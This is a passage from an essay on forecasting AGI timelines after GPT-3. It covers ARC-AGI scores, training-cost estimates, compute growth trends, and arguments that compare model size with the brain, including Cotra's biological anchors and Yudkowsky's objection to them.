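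The dispute is partly about what a forecaster wants to predict. Someone who needs correct invoices gets no benefit from a model with 44% accuracy per digit, so for that user the jump is real. The criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues matters more for the claim that such jumps are unpredictable. If a finer measure improves steadily in small models, researchers can use it to predict a jump. But they need to know which task to measure and how to award partial credit, and nobody has such a measure for an ability like running a business.

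### What ARC-AGI measures

Gwern thought that standard benchmarks missed the flexibility that impressed people who used GPT-3. He suggested in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that researchers might measure it with something like the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had published the corpus in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles have the same format as a few-shot prompt, but nearly every one has a different rule, so recognizing a familiar task should help less.

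The puzzles are easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task in the harder ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third version, which replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to explore, infer the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of these games.

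The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has reported these results for AI systems:

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), at $0.52 per task | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at the test's release in March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Standard harness | 62.7% |
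| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them. The 37-point gap therefore reflects how well the whole system manages its memory, which doesn't depend only on the network's ability to learn. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the one to compare across companies.

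It also matters whether the developers could see the tasks. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can prepare a system for them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100% in July 2026 for an agent called Tycho, but Tycho played the public demonstration games, so its score isn't comparable with those in the table.

These results are strong evidence against the view that systems built on language models can only retrieve what they have already seen. They support the inference people drew from GPT-3 much less. The score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by only five points in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, even with larger models and better data. The large gains began in late 2024 with models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3, an early model of this kind, scored 75.7% that December, after training that included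 many of the public ARC puzzles. Few-shot learning as Brown and colleagues tested it, in which a network trained only to predict text gave one immediate answer, never came close to solving the test.

A good score on the grid puzzles doesn't require broad knowledge either. ARC Prize gave one of its 2025 paper awards for a network with about 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3, that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another system, with no earlier training and no outside data, scored 20–34% and 4% on the same tests by adjusting its parameters to each puzzle separately. GPT-3 could translate sentences and answer questions about history, which neither system can do, but it solved none of the puzzles.

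## What GPT-3's low cost implied

Some of the people who expected a larger GPT-3 to be much more capable also thought that somebody could build one almost immediately. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 for a few million dollars. Governments and large companies spend thousands of times as much on single projects, so they could already afford to train a model with a hundred times more compute.

This affects forecasts because a developer can get more compute much faster by spending more than by waiting for prices to fall. Carey (2018) assumed in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the price of compute falls by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would wait 8 to 24 years for a hundredfold increase in compute. A developer with a hundred times more money could have it as soon as the machines were installed.

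### Estimates of the price

Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, made the best-known estimate for Lambda Labs, a company that rents out computers for AI. OpenAI had used V100 chips, made by Nvidia. Li assumed that each could do 28 trillion operations a second and that a customer could rent one for $1.50 an hour:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 28 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 355 years on one chip

355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 = $4.66 million

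Li estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million, but the chips could be faster or slower than the estimate assumes. The V100 has circuits specialized for neural networks, and Li thought that some language models might run up to twice as fast, which would cut the cost by up to half. But chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, which would raise the cost. Training GPT-3 required multiple chips because its parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the largest single chip Li considered had 48 gigabytes of memory.

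*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a figure of about $5 million, also based on list prices, and notes that big customers may get steep discounts. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) gives a range of $5–12 million.

These figures cover only computing and leave out most of what a new competitor would have to pay for. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and many others at OpenAI helped them. One contemporary guessed from the length of the author list and the size of the company that labor had cost another $10 million. The seven smaller models in the paper add about 14% to the computing bill. Gwern believed that OpenAI had needed to train the full model only once because of its earlier scaling research, but that research also cost money. He thought the whole project had cost much more than $5 million, though OpenAI could spread the expense over later models.

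Renting a V100 for a year at $1.50 an hour cost about $13,000, while buying one cost about $10,000. A company that built its own cluster could therefore pay less per operation, but it would need the money up front, along with buildings, power and fast connections between the chips.

Even several times $5 million would have been a small sum for a government. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $28 billion in recent dollars. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, ITER, the international fusion reactor, has a budget more than 5,000 times GPT-3's. IBM reputedly spent over $5 million in the 1990s on the final version of Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess.

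### Jones's overhang

In July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, these numbers led the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones to fear that the world was already in an AI overhang, a period in which people could build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realized that it's possible (*Are we in an AI overhang?*, 2020). When somebody finally builds it, the system is far more capable than anyone expected. *Developmental Stages of GPTs* had suggested that GPT-3 at least made such an overhang less likely. Jones feared that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

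Jones estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, and rounded the total to $100 billion. A model costing $1 billion would take 1% of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that he thought was much further from making money than language models. In his view, executives only had to stop treating language models as pure research and start asking when they would turn a profit.

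For the price of compute, Jones spread the cost of a V100 over one year of use, which gave about $1,000 per PF-day. He then repeated the calculation for a $1,000 gaming card running at its theoretical maximum speed and got $25. He regarded the second figure as a lower bound, because if anyone could really get compute that cheaply, somebody would have trained GPT-3 much sooner. Lukas Finnveden's price, from his extrapolation of GPT-3's test scores, is between the two. Multiplying these prices by GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days gives:

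| Source of the price | Price per PF-day | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, lower bound | $25 | $91,000 | $9 million | $91 million |
| Finnveden | $360 | $1.3 million | $130 million | $1.3 billion |
| Jones, V100 | $1,000 | $3.6 million | $360 million | $3.6 billion |
| Li | $1,260 | $4.6 million | $460 million | $4.6 billion |

Jones used $1 billion as a round figure for the cost of both a hundredfold and a thousandfold increase in compute over GPT-3. At $1,000 per PF-day, $1 billion would buy about 275 times GPT-3's compute, so a thousandfold increase for that money would require cheaper hardware. But every figure in the table is within the yearly budget of a large technology company, and such a company could afford a hundredfold increase even if the true price were several times the highest one listed.

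If the thousandfold model was obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work, Jones expected investors to supply money until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world's output. That might leave room for another thousandfold increase, at about $1 trillion per model. Governments had made an effort of this size before, since the Apollo program took a share of American output that would be worth about $1 trillion today. If the thousandfold model was not an obvious rival to people, he thought progress would slow to the pace at which hardware got cheaper.

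### Whether money was the limit

Jones also listed constraints other than money, and was least worried about text. He assumed that training data should grow with the square root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute would require about 10 trillion tokens. He estimated that the world's 130 million books contained more than that. Ten trillion tokens was far more than the 2020 rule for dividing compute implied, and close to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended two years later. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which suggests that Jones was right not to expect a shortage of text to prevent a model of this size.

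Jones was more worried about the engineering. Connecting 500,000 chips is very different from connecting 500, and he thought that developing and testing the necessary methods might take longer than a few months. Chips were also scarce. Jones estimated that the V100s for one GPT-3 made up about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers, so several companies building models at a hundred times its scale at the same time could use up the whole supply. These limits would only delay larger models, but delays mattered because his forecast was measured in months.

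Jones was less concerned about the cost of running the model. He put GPT-3's output at about 500 pages per dollar, so a model a thousand times larger would cost $2 a page. That is cheap compared with hiring a writer but expensive for casual experiments. Competition might also reduce profits, because a company couldn't patent a trained model the way a drug company patents a medicine. Jones thought that replacing human labor would be profitable enough to attract many companies anyway.

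Some readers doubted that companies would see it this way. One saw no use for GPT-3 at Google, whose email service already suggested text more cheaply. Another replied that a better way of representing the content of web pages could be worth billions to Google's search and advertising business. In the comments on *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a reader asked what anyone had earned to cover even the first $5–12 million. Research budgets are finite, and a company needs a reason to spend its budget on a single enormous model.

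*Summary of Scaling AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, makes a similar point with evidence from the early 2020s. Compute for the largest models was growing more slowly than before, and demand for them seemed to be weakening. Larger models were expensive to train and run, and many abilities improved less with each increase in scale. This was consistent with the loss curves, which predicted that a hundredfold increase would lower GPT-3's loss by only about a fifth.

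Gwern believed in the overhang but didn't expect companies to use it soon. *The Scaling Hypothesis* predicted that few organizations were likely to change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. By 2021 he thought GPT-3 had reached the limit of what an ordinary industrial research budget could pay for. In his view, a much larger model would need more money, perhaps a tenth of what a drug company loses on a failed medicine, and someone who believed in scaling enough to ask for it. Although GPT-3's low price is strong evidence that larger models were possible, it is therefore only a weak guide to when anyone would build them.

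### The trend that also supported long timelines

People had been thinking about the cost of ever larger models for two years before GPT-3. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about tenfold a year and more than 300,000-fold in total. (AI Impacts records that OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and some early discussions use that figure.) Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers using, and paying for, more chips at once.

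OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually end this growth in training compute. But the hardware for the largest runs had cost less than $10 million, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI thought the growth might continue for several more years. Someone who expected AGI to need a few more tenfold increases in compute could conclude that it was only a few years away.

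Carey showed that the same trend could support the opposite conclusion. His calculation has three steps:

1. Compute grows tenfold in slightly less than a year, while its price falls tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment therefore rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program and the largest experiment at the time, cost about $10 million.
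3. The United States spent about 1% of its yearly output on the Manhattan Project at its peak. A similar effort in 2018 would have been worth $200 billion, or 20,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

A factor of 20,000 is 4.3 orders of magnitude, so the trend would reach the government's limit in five to six years. A private company with $20 billion to spend would reach its own limit in about 3.7 to 4.6 years. Specialized chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years unless AI itself transformed the economy. Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, had just told a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for five years with existing hardware technology, a prediction Carey called bold.

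Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, later recalled people extending the trend in the same way between 2018 and 2021. They calculated that a single training run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, which nobody would pay. They reasoned that unless AGI arrived before then, growth in compute would stall and the field would enter an "AI winter", a period of lost interest and funding. Gwern calculated that compute could reach his estimate of the human level by 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.4 months, but remarked in a note to *The Scaling Hypothesis* that predictions like this were a good reason to expect the trend to break.

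Rapid growth in spending makes AGI more likely in the near future but, if AGI doesn't arrive, leaves less room for spending to grow afterwards. More spending could quickly supply a thousand times GPT-3's compute, so AGI could come soon if it needs only that much. If it needs a billion times GPT-3's compute, spending would probably reach its limit first, and AGI would then have to wait a long time for cheaper hardware.

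GPT-3 fell below the compute trend that both sides were extending. It used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas the compute used in the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* calculated in 2021 that a model on the trend line would need roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2–1.5 billion. GPT-3 looked so cheap partly because developers had stopped increasing their largest runs at the old rate well before they reached the limits of what they could afford.

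### How soon larger models came

In January 2022 it was still reasonable to think that growth was ending. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, wrote that a slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply and very large models were difficult to engineer. The publicly known models of the first year and a half after GPT-3 had used at most a few times its compute. These are some of the larger models that followed:

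| Model | Months after GPT-3 | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 18 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| PaLM (Google) | 22 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 34 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 64 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 61 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

Jones's forecast of projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months was wrong. Nine months after his post, he called it shrill and admitted that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He had assumed that other people were reacting to GPT-3 roughly as he was, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed that developers could afford much larger models, but persuading anyone to pay for them was harder than he had thought. The delay was somewhat shorter than publication dates suggest, because DeepMind had apparently started work on Gopher long before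 announcing it.

Companies eventually spent the money. In 2022 Gwern expected runs costing $10 million to become an ordinary business expense. In 2025 he revisited *The Scaling Hypothesis* and answered his old question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race to build vastly larger systems: "Roughly, yes." The race came later than Jones feared, and ChatGPT's popularity did more to start it than GPT-3's test scores.

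Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. That means it has doubled about every five months, much slower than the 3.4 months OpenAI had found. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced a model with more than 250,000 times GPT-3's compute by the time Grok 4 came out, whose training run is the largest Epoch knows of. Researchers who later examined more systems from 2012 to 2022 also found slower growth than OpenAI had, with compute doubling in nearly six months.

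Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If compute grows fivefold a year while costs grow 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute every year. Compute would then have become roughly six times cheaper over the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and training Grok 4 would have cost between $330 million and $1.2 billion, based on Finnveden's and Li's prices for GPT-3. This estimate extrapolates from trends across many models, and xAI's own costs may have been different.

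Even so, the result is close to what some people expected soon after GPT-3. Bryan Catanzaro, who led applied deep-learning research at Nvidia, said in *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling* that a company might well spend $1 billion on computing to train one language model within five years. Jones's estimate of $1 billion for a thousandfold increase was also about right. He was therefore right about what companies could afford, though those who said companies wouldn't act on it quickly were right about the first two years.

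Supporters of the stall argument were right that compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months, but the slowdown didn't cause an AI winter. Compute kept growing at a rate companies could afford, and the models kept improving. Barnett considers this important evidence for scaling, because developers got these improvements with much less compute than the old trend would have provided. Anyone who expected long timelines because that trend was unaffordable should have shortened them after learning that progress didn't depend on it.

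By the same calculation, if the largest training run cost about $1 billion in 2025 and the cost keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will pass Carey's limit of $200 billion around 2030. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue until about then, but one reason growth might slow is that about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI thinks longer runs could stop contributing after 2027, which would slow growth unless developers make up for it with more chips.

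The other reason is that the leading companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they use most of them, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up production from there would require dramatic changes in the economy. In 2020, by contrast, one company could multiply its compute a hundredfold without the world needing many more chip factories.

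## Whether the size of the brain marked a target

Companies could pay for models hundreds or thousands of times larger than GPT-3, but forecasters couldn't tell from that how large a model AGI would need. The human brain was the only known example of general intelligence, so some people took its size as the target. They compared a network's parameters with the brain's synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Learning changes the strength of synapses, much as training changes parameters.

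A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, about 600 to 6,000 times the number of parameters in GPT-3 (1.75 × 10¹¹). OpenAI had just made its largest model more than a hundred times bigger in 15 months, and two more increases of that size would give a model more parameters than the brain has synapses.

### From synapse counts to dates

To turn the gap into a date, a forecaster also has to assume how fast models will grow. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, two different assumptions give:

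| Assumed growth in parameters | Reaches 10¹⁴ | Reaches 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | early 2023 | early 2024 |
| Doubling every two years | late 2038 | 2045 |

The first rate is slower than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the second is about as fast as computer chips have traditionally improved. Switching between the two rates moves the date by 15 to 21 years. A tenfold error in the synapse count moves it by one year at the faster rate and about seven years at the slower one.

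In an answer to *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near?* (2021), a question on the forum LessWrong, one writer told the fast version as a story. The writer called a parameter "closely analogous" to a synapse and matched OpenAI's first GPT model with an ant, GPT-2 with a bee and GPT-3 with a mouse. In the story, developers reach 100 trillion parameters by 2022 and build the first AGI, with a quadrillion parameters, in 2023. The writer gave the story's future events fairly high probabilities and thought there was "a fairly high chance of AGI in the next 10 years".

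The story's trend also included ZeRO-Infinity, described as a cat-sized network with 32 trillion parameters. ZeRO-Infinity is actually Microsoft software for fitting very large models into the memory of many chips, and nobody had used it to train a language model of that size. *What if AGI is near?*, another post from the period, quoted a forecast by Nvidia's chief executive that models would pass 100 trillion parameters by 2023. A model that large wouldn't necessarily use a brain-sized amount of computation, because some designs use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token.

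Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joked in 2020 that GPT-3's performance suggested that "the answer to life, the universe and everything is just 4.398 trillion parameters". Gwern quotes the remark in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The number is easy to mistake for a forecast of this kind, but it is 2⁴², and 42 is the answer to that question in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A model of that size would have 25 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but their number would still be less than a twentieth of the lowest synapse estimate.

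### Human-level loss at brain size

A separate calculation appeared to support using synapse counts, which may seem arbitrary. If one extends the loss curve from GPT-3 to human performance, the model at that point can come out about as large as a brain.

The calculation begins with Gwern's guess that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person. If error means perplexity, human performance is a loss of about 1.04 nats per token, which takes roughly 40,000 times GPT-3's compute. By the 2020 rule, the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute:

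40,000^0.73 ≈ 2,300

2,300 × 175 billion ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters

This is well inside the range of synapse counts. But other reasonable ways of doing the calculation give very different answers:

| Human loss (nats per token) | Method | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86, half of GPT-3's loss | 2020 compute curve and rule for model size | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1.04, half of GPT-3's perplexity | The same | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
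| 1.04 | 2020 formula for model size alone | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 2.09, from Gwern's figure of 0.7 bits per character | 2020 formula for model size alone | 5 × 10⁹ |

The largest result is more than a million times the smallest. The last row uses the figure that comes most directly from tests on people. If that figure is right, a model much smaller than GPT-3 would already match human performance. The match with the brain therefore depends mainly on a guess about how well people predict text.

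The model size needed to reach human-level loss also depends on the curve. The 2020 formulas have no irreducible loss, so under them a large enough model can reach any loss above zero. The refitted Chinchilla formula levels off at 1.82 nats, so on that curve no model would reach the human-level loss of 1.04. The two formulas describe different text, divided into tokens differently, so their losses aren't directly comparable, but the second shows that human-level loss might not correspond to any model size.

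### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report made a more careful comparison, using amounts of computation instead of counting parts. It distinguished the compute needed to run a brain-like system from the much larger amount needed to train one. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much training it would take to produce a neural network that does as much, and then allowed for better algorithms in the future.

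Her starting point came from Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he tried to estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. One of his methods counts the signals passing through synapses:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each receives a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
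3. Reproducing the effect of each signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough. He saw a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. These figures assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

Cotra assumed that artificial networks would be somewhat less efficient than the brain. Her central estimate was that a model would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it would take something like 10¹³ examples.

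The length of each example makes a huge difference. When a model predicts the next word, it can find out immediately whether it was right, whereas someone running a company may wait months to learn whether a decision was good. Cotra called this length the horizon. In her neural-network anchors, the amount of training compute is roughly:

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 10¹³ examples × horizon in seconds

Her full set of anchors, in round figures, was:

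| Anchor | What it is based on | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation over about 32 years | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10²⁹–10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 10³²–10³⁵ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁵–10³⁸ | 15% |
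| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems as they evolved | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. She also spread each anchor over a wide range and raised the lifetime figure.

Some of the anchors are strange. Cotra's genome anchor, for example, used about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, fewer than GPT-2 has. Alexander pointed out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than a person's, so genome size is a poor guide to ability.

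In the estimate for evolution, nearly all the computation comes from tiny worms called nematodes, because there are so many of them. Alexander gave the total as 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2022 but as 10⁴⁵ in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A developer who repeated evolution on a computer might also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*, one participant replied that this hardly mattered, since nobody would get anywhere near that much compute.

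GPT-3 used about a third of the basic lifetime figure, so anyone who trusted that anchor could conclude that AGI was close. The lowest short-horizon figure is about 300,000 times GPT-3's compute, and the middle anchors are hundreds of millions of times GPT-3's compute or more. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, and results from later models supported her judgment. In 2025, Grok 4 used about 500 times the lifetime figure and still didn't meet the standard of matching people at nearly all intellectual work. Models trained with current methods evidently learn much less from each operation than a growing child does.

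### How a synapse differs from a parameter

A parameter is a number that stays fixed after training, while a synapse's strength can change from moment to moment, and its effect depends on the timing of signals and on the chemicals around it. A synapse might be worth several parameters. But synapses are also noisy, and a brain has to control a body. The writer who compared GPT-3 with a mouse thought this favored artificial networks, which can use all their capacity on the task at hand. The writer noted that elephants have larger brains than people but aren't smarter.

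Networks also reuse parameters in ways that brains can't. An image-recognition network may apply the same small set of parameters to every part of a picture, whereas the visual system needs separate synapses for each part. A network can therefore have far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses for the same work.

Comparing operations per second avoids some of these problems but introduces another, because a network can run at almost any speed. GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At five tokens a second, roughly the pace of a person reading, it runs at about 1/570 of Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At about 2,900 tokens a second it reaches that figure, although the network is no more capable than before.

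Estimates of the brain's computation also differ widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at 10¹³ operations a second in 1988, based largely on the retina, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later put it at 2 × 10¹⁶. Some forecasters answered that such errors matter less when computers improve exponentially. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has measured, a thousandfold error changes the predicted date by only about four years. This holds only if the growth continues and reaching the brain's level produces AGI.

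Irpan shortened his own forecast in a 2020 post, but in the same post he rejected arguments that extend a trend in computing power until it meets a figure for the brain. He thought such figures were invented and the arguments oversimplified the problem. A person could therefore find GPT-3 persuasive evidence for scale without believing that brain size indicated how much scale was necessary.

### Yudkowsky's objection

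The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known attack on these methods in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which is written as imagined conversations with forecasters from several decades. Moravec had expected human-level AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but AGI didn't follow.

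Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available;
- how much researchers know about building intelligence;
- how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge.

As people learn more about how to build AGI, the amount of hardware it needs falls, so at some point the growing supply of hardware will be enough. Forecasters can extrapolate that supply from a graph, but they have no graph of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much hardware AGI would need at each level of it. The brain shows how much computation one design uses, but Yudkowsky thought this was almost no help in predicting when AGI would arrive.

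He compared computation to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in completely different ways. A neuron typically fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can carry out billions of steps one after another, and some tasks that take neurons a lot of computation take little when done in sequence. He was confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind as capable as a person's with less computation than the brain uses.

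He thought evolution was no better a guide. It searched through random changes, whereas researchers can understand a problem and try a solution they have reason to expect will work. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, differs from both because it calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss. The amount of computation evolution used therefore doesn't show how much researchers or gradient descent will need.

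In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern drew nearly the opposite lesson from Moravec. He cited Moravec's later forecast, from 1998, that affordable machines would reach the range between lizards and mice in the 2010s and rival people in the 2020s. Gwern took the start of the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two gaming cards, as support for Moravec. Much of the disagreement comes from which computers one counts. For his earlier date, Moravec assumed that researchers would use the largest supercomputers for AI, but in 1998 he explained that researchers couldn't get access to those machines and would have to wait for cheap hardware.

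### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who had used Cotra's report in his own forecasting, agreed with most criticisms of it. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method was still useful for setting a limit on how long AGI will take. By the time developers can afford to train a transformative model by one very expensive route, somebody will probably have done it by that route or a cheaper one. The date when they can afford it is therefore a rough upper limit, even if developers eventually use a completely different method.

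Karnofsky applied this to evolution in his direct reply to Yudkowsky. He saw good reason to believe that people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had. He thought evolution's total computation was far too high to be a central estimate but still relevant as a limit. He noted that even this anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI within the century.

Karnofsky also took the 20-watt comparison seriously. He would have been interested in a forecast based on power if AI had improved steadily with its useful power consumption, shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and begun to master vision and speech as it approached the brain's power. He thought AI had followed a pattern like this with computation. Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 seemed to him impressively close for its time, since he expected transformative AI around 2060.

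Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about limits. An upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy route works at all, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that the abilities of a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design probably would work, given enough compute and decades of improvements. Their disagreement was about whether scaling would continue to produce new abilities, which can't be settled by measuring the brain.

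Karnofsky's defense is reasonable for someone who would otherwise expect AGI to take centuries. It is much less useful to people who shortened their forecasts because of GPT-3, since they needed evidence that a fairly *small* amount of compute would be enough, which an upper limit doesn't provide. Karnofsky acknowledged that the report had lengthened his own forecast by showing him that some arguments from biology for an early date were weaker than he had thought.

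Alexander judged the anchors more favorably in his 2026 review. He found that the highest and lowest roughly canceled out, so keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed Cotra's forecast. He thought her main error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. He also thought there had not yet been a change of method as large as Yudkowsky expected. But AGI hadn't arrived when he wrote, so he could say only that the anchors still looked plausible, and he acknowledged that this might be luck.

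### What models could do below brain size

No model with a published parameter count has come close to 10¹⁴ while using all its parameters on each token. The table compares some that developers described publicly, using scores on the MMLU exam questions:

| Model | Parameters | Share of 10¹⁴ synapses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.18% | 43.9% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 0.07% | 67.6% |
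| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 0.54% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 0.41% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion, 37 billion used per token | 0.67% | 87.1% |

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced the MMLU test, estimated that experts would score about 90%. DeepSeek-V3 came close with fewer than 1% as many parameters as the lowest synapse estimate. Its developer then trained the same network to reason at length, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, solved about 80% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. Neither model is AGI, and exam questions are a narrow test. But both models have many of the abilities that people once expected only from a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

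Parameter counts were also a poor measure of progress. Chinchilla had less than half of GPT-3's parameters but scored 24 points higher, largely because DeepMind had trained it on more text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their latest models, so nobody outside these companies can extend the table to the strongest systems.

The cost of training makes a conventional brain-sized model very unlikely so far. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens:

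6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

This would take about 2,400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and more than a hundred times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3. A developer could reach the same parameter count sooner by training on less text or using only a few of the parameters for each token, but the model would then match the brain only in parameter count.

*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) assumed for the sake of argument that scale alone would suffice, and suggested that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might then be enough for something close to AGI. But it warned that training such a model, and perhaps running it, might be too expensive to make it reliable and general enough for practical use.

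## What a trillion times more compute could build

Cotra started from particular designs, such as a network as large as a brain, and estimated how much compute each would take to train. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo fixed the amount of compute instead and asked what AI developers could build with it. An estimate for a single design assumes that anyone with that much compute would use it for that design, but a developer with enough compute to repeat evolution on a computer would probably find a better use for it. A reviewer who disliked much of the post considered this change of question its most valuable contribution.

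### The hypothetical

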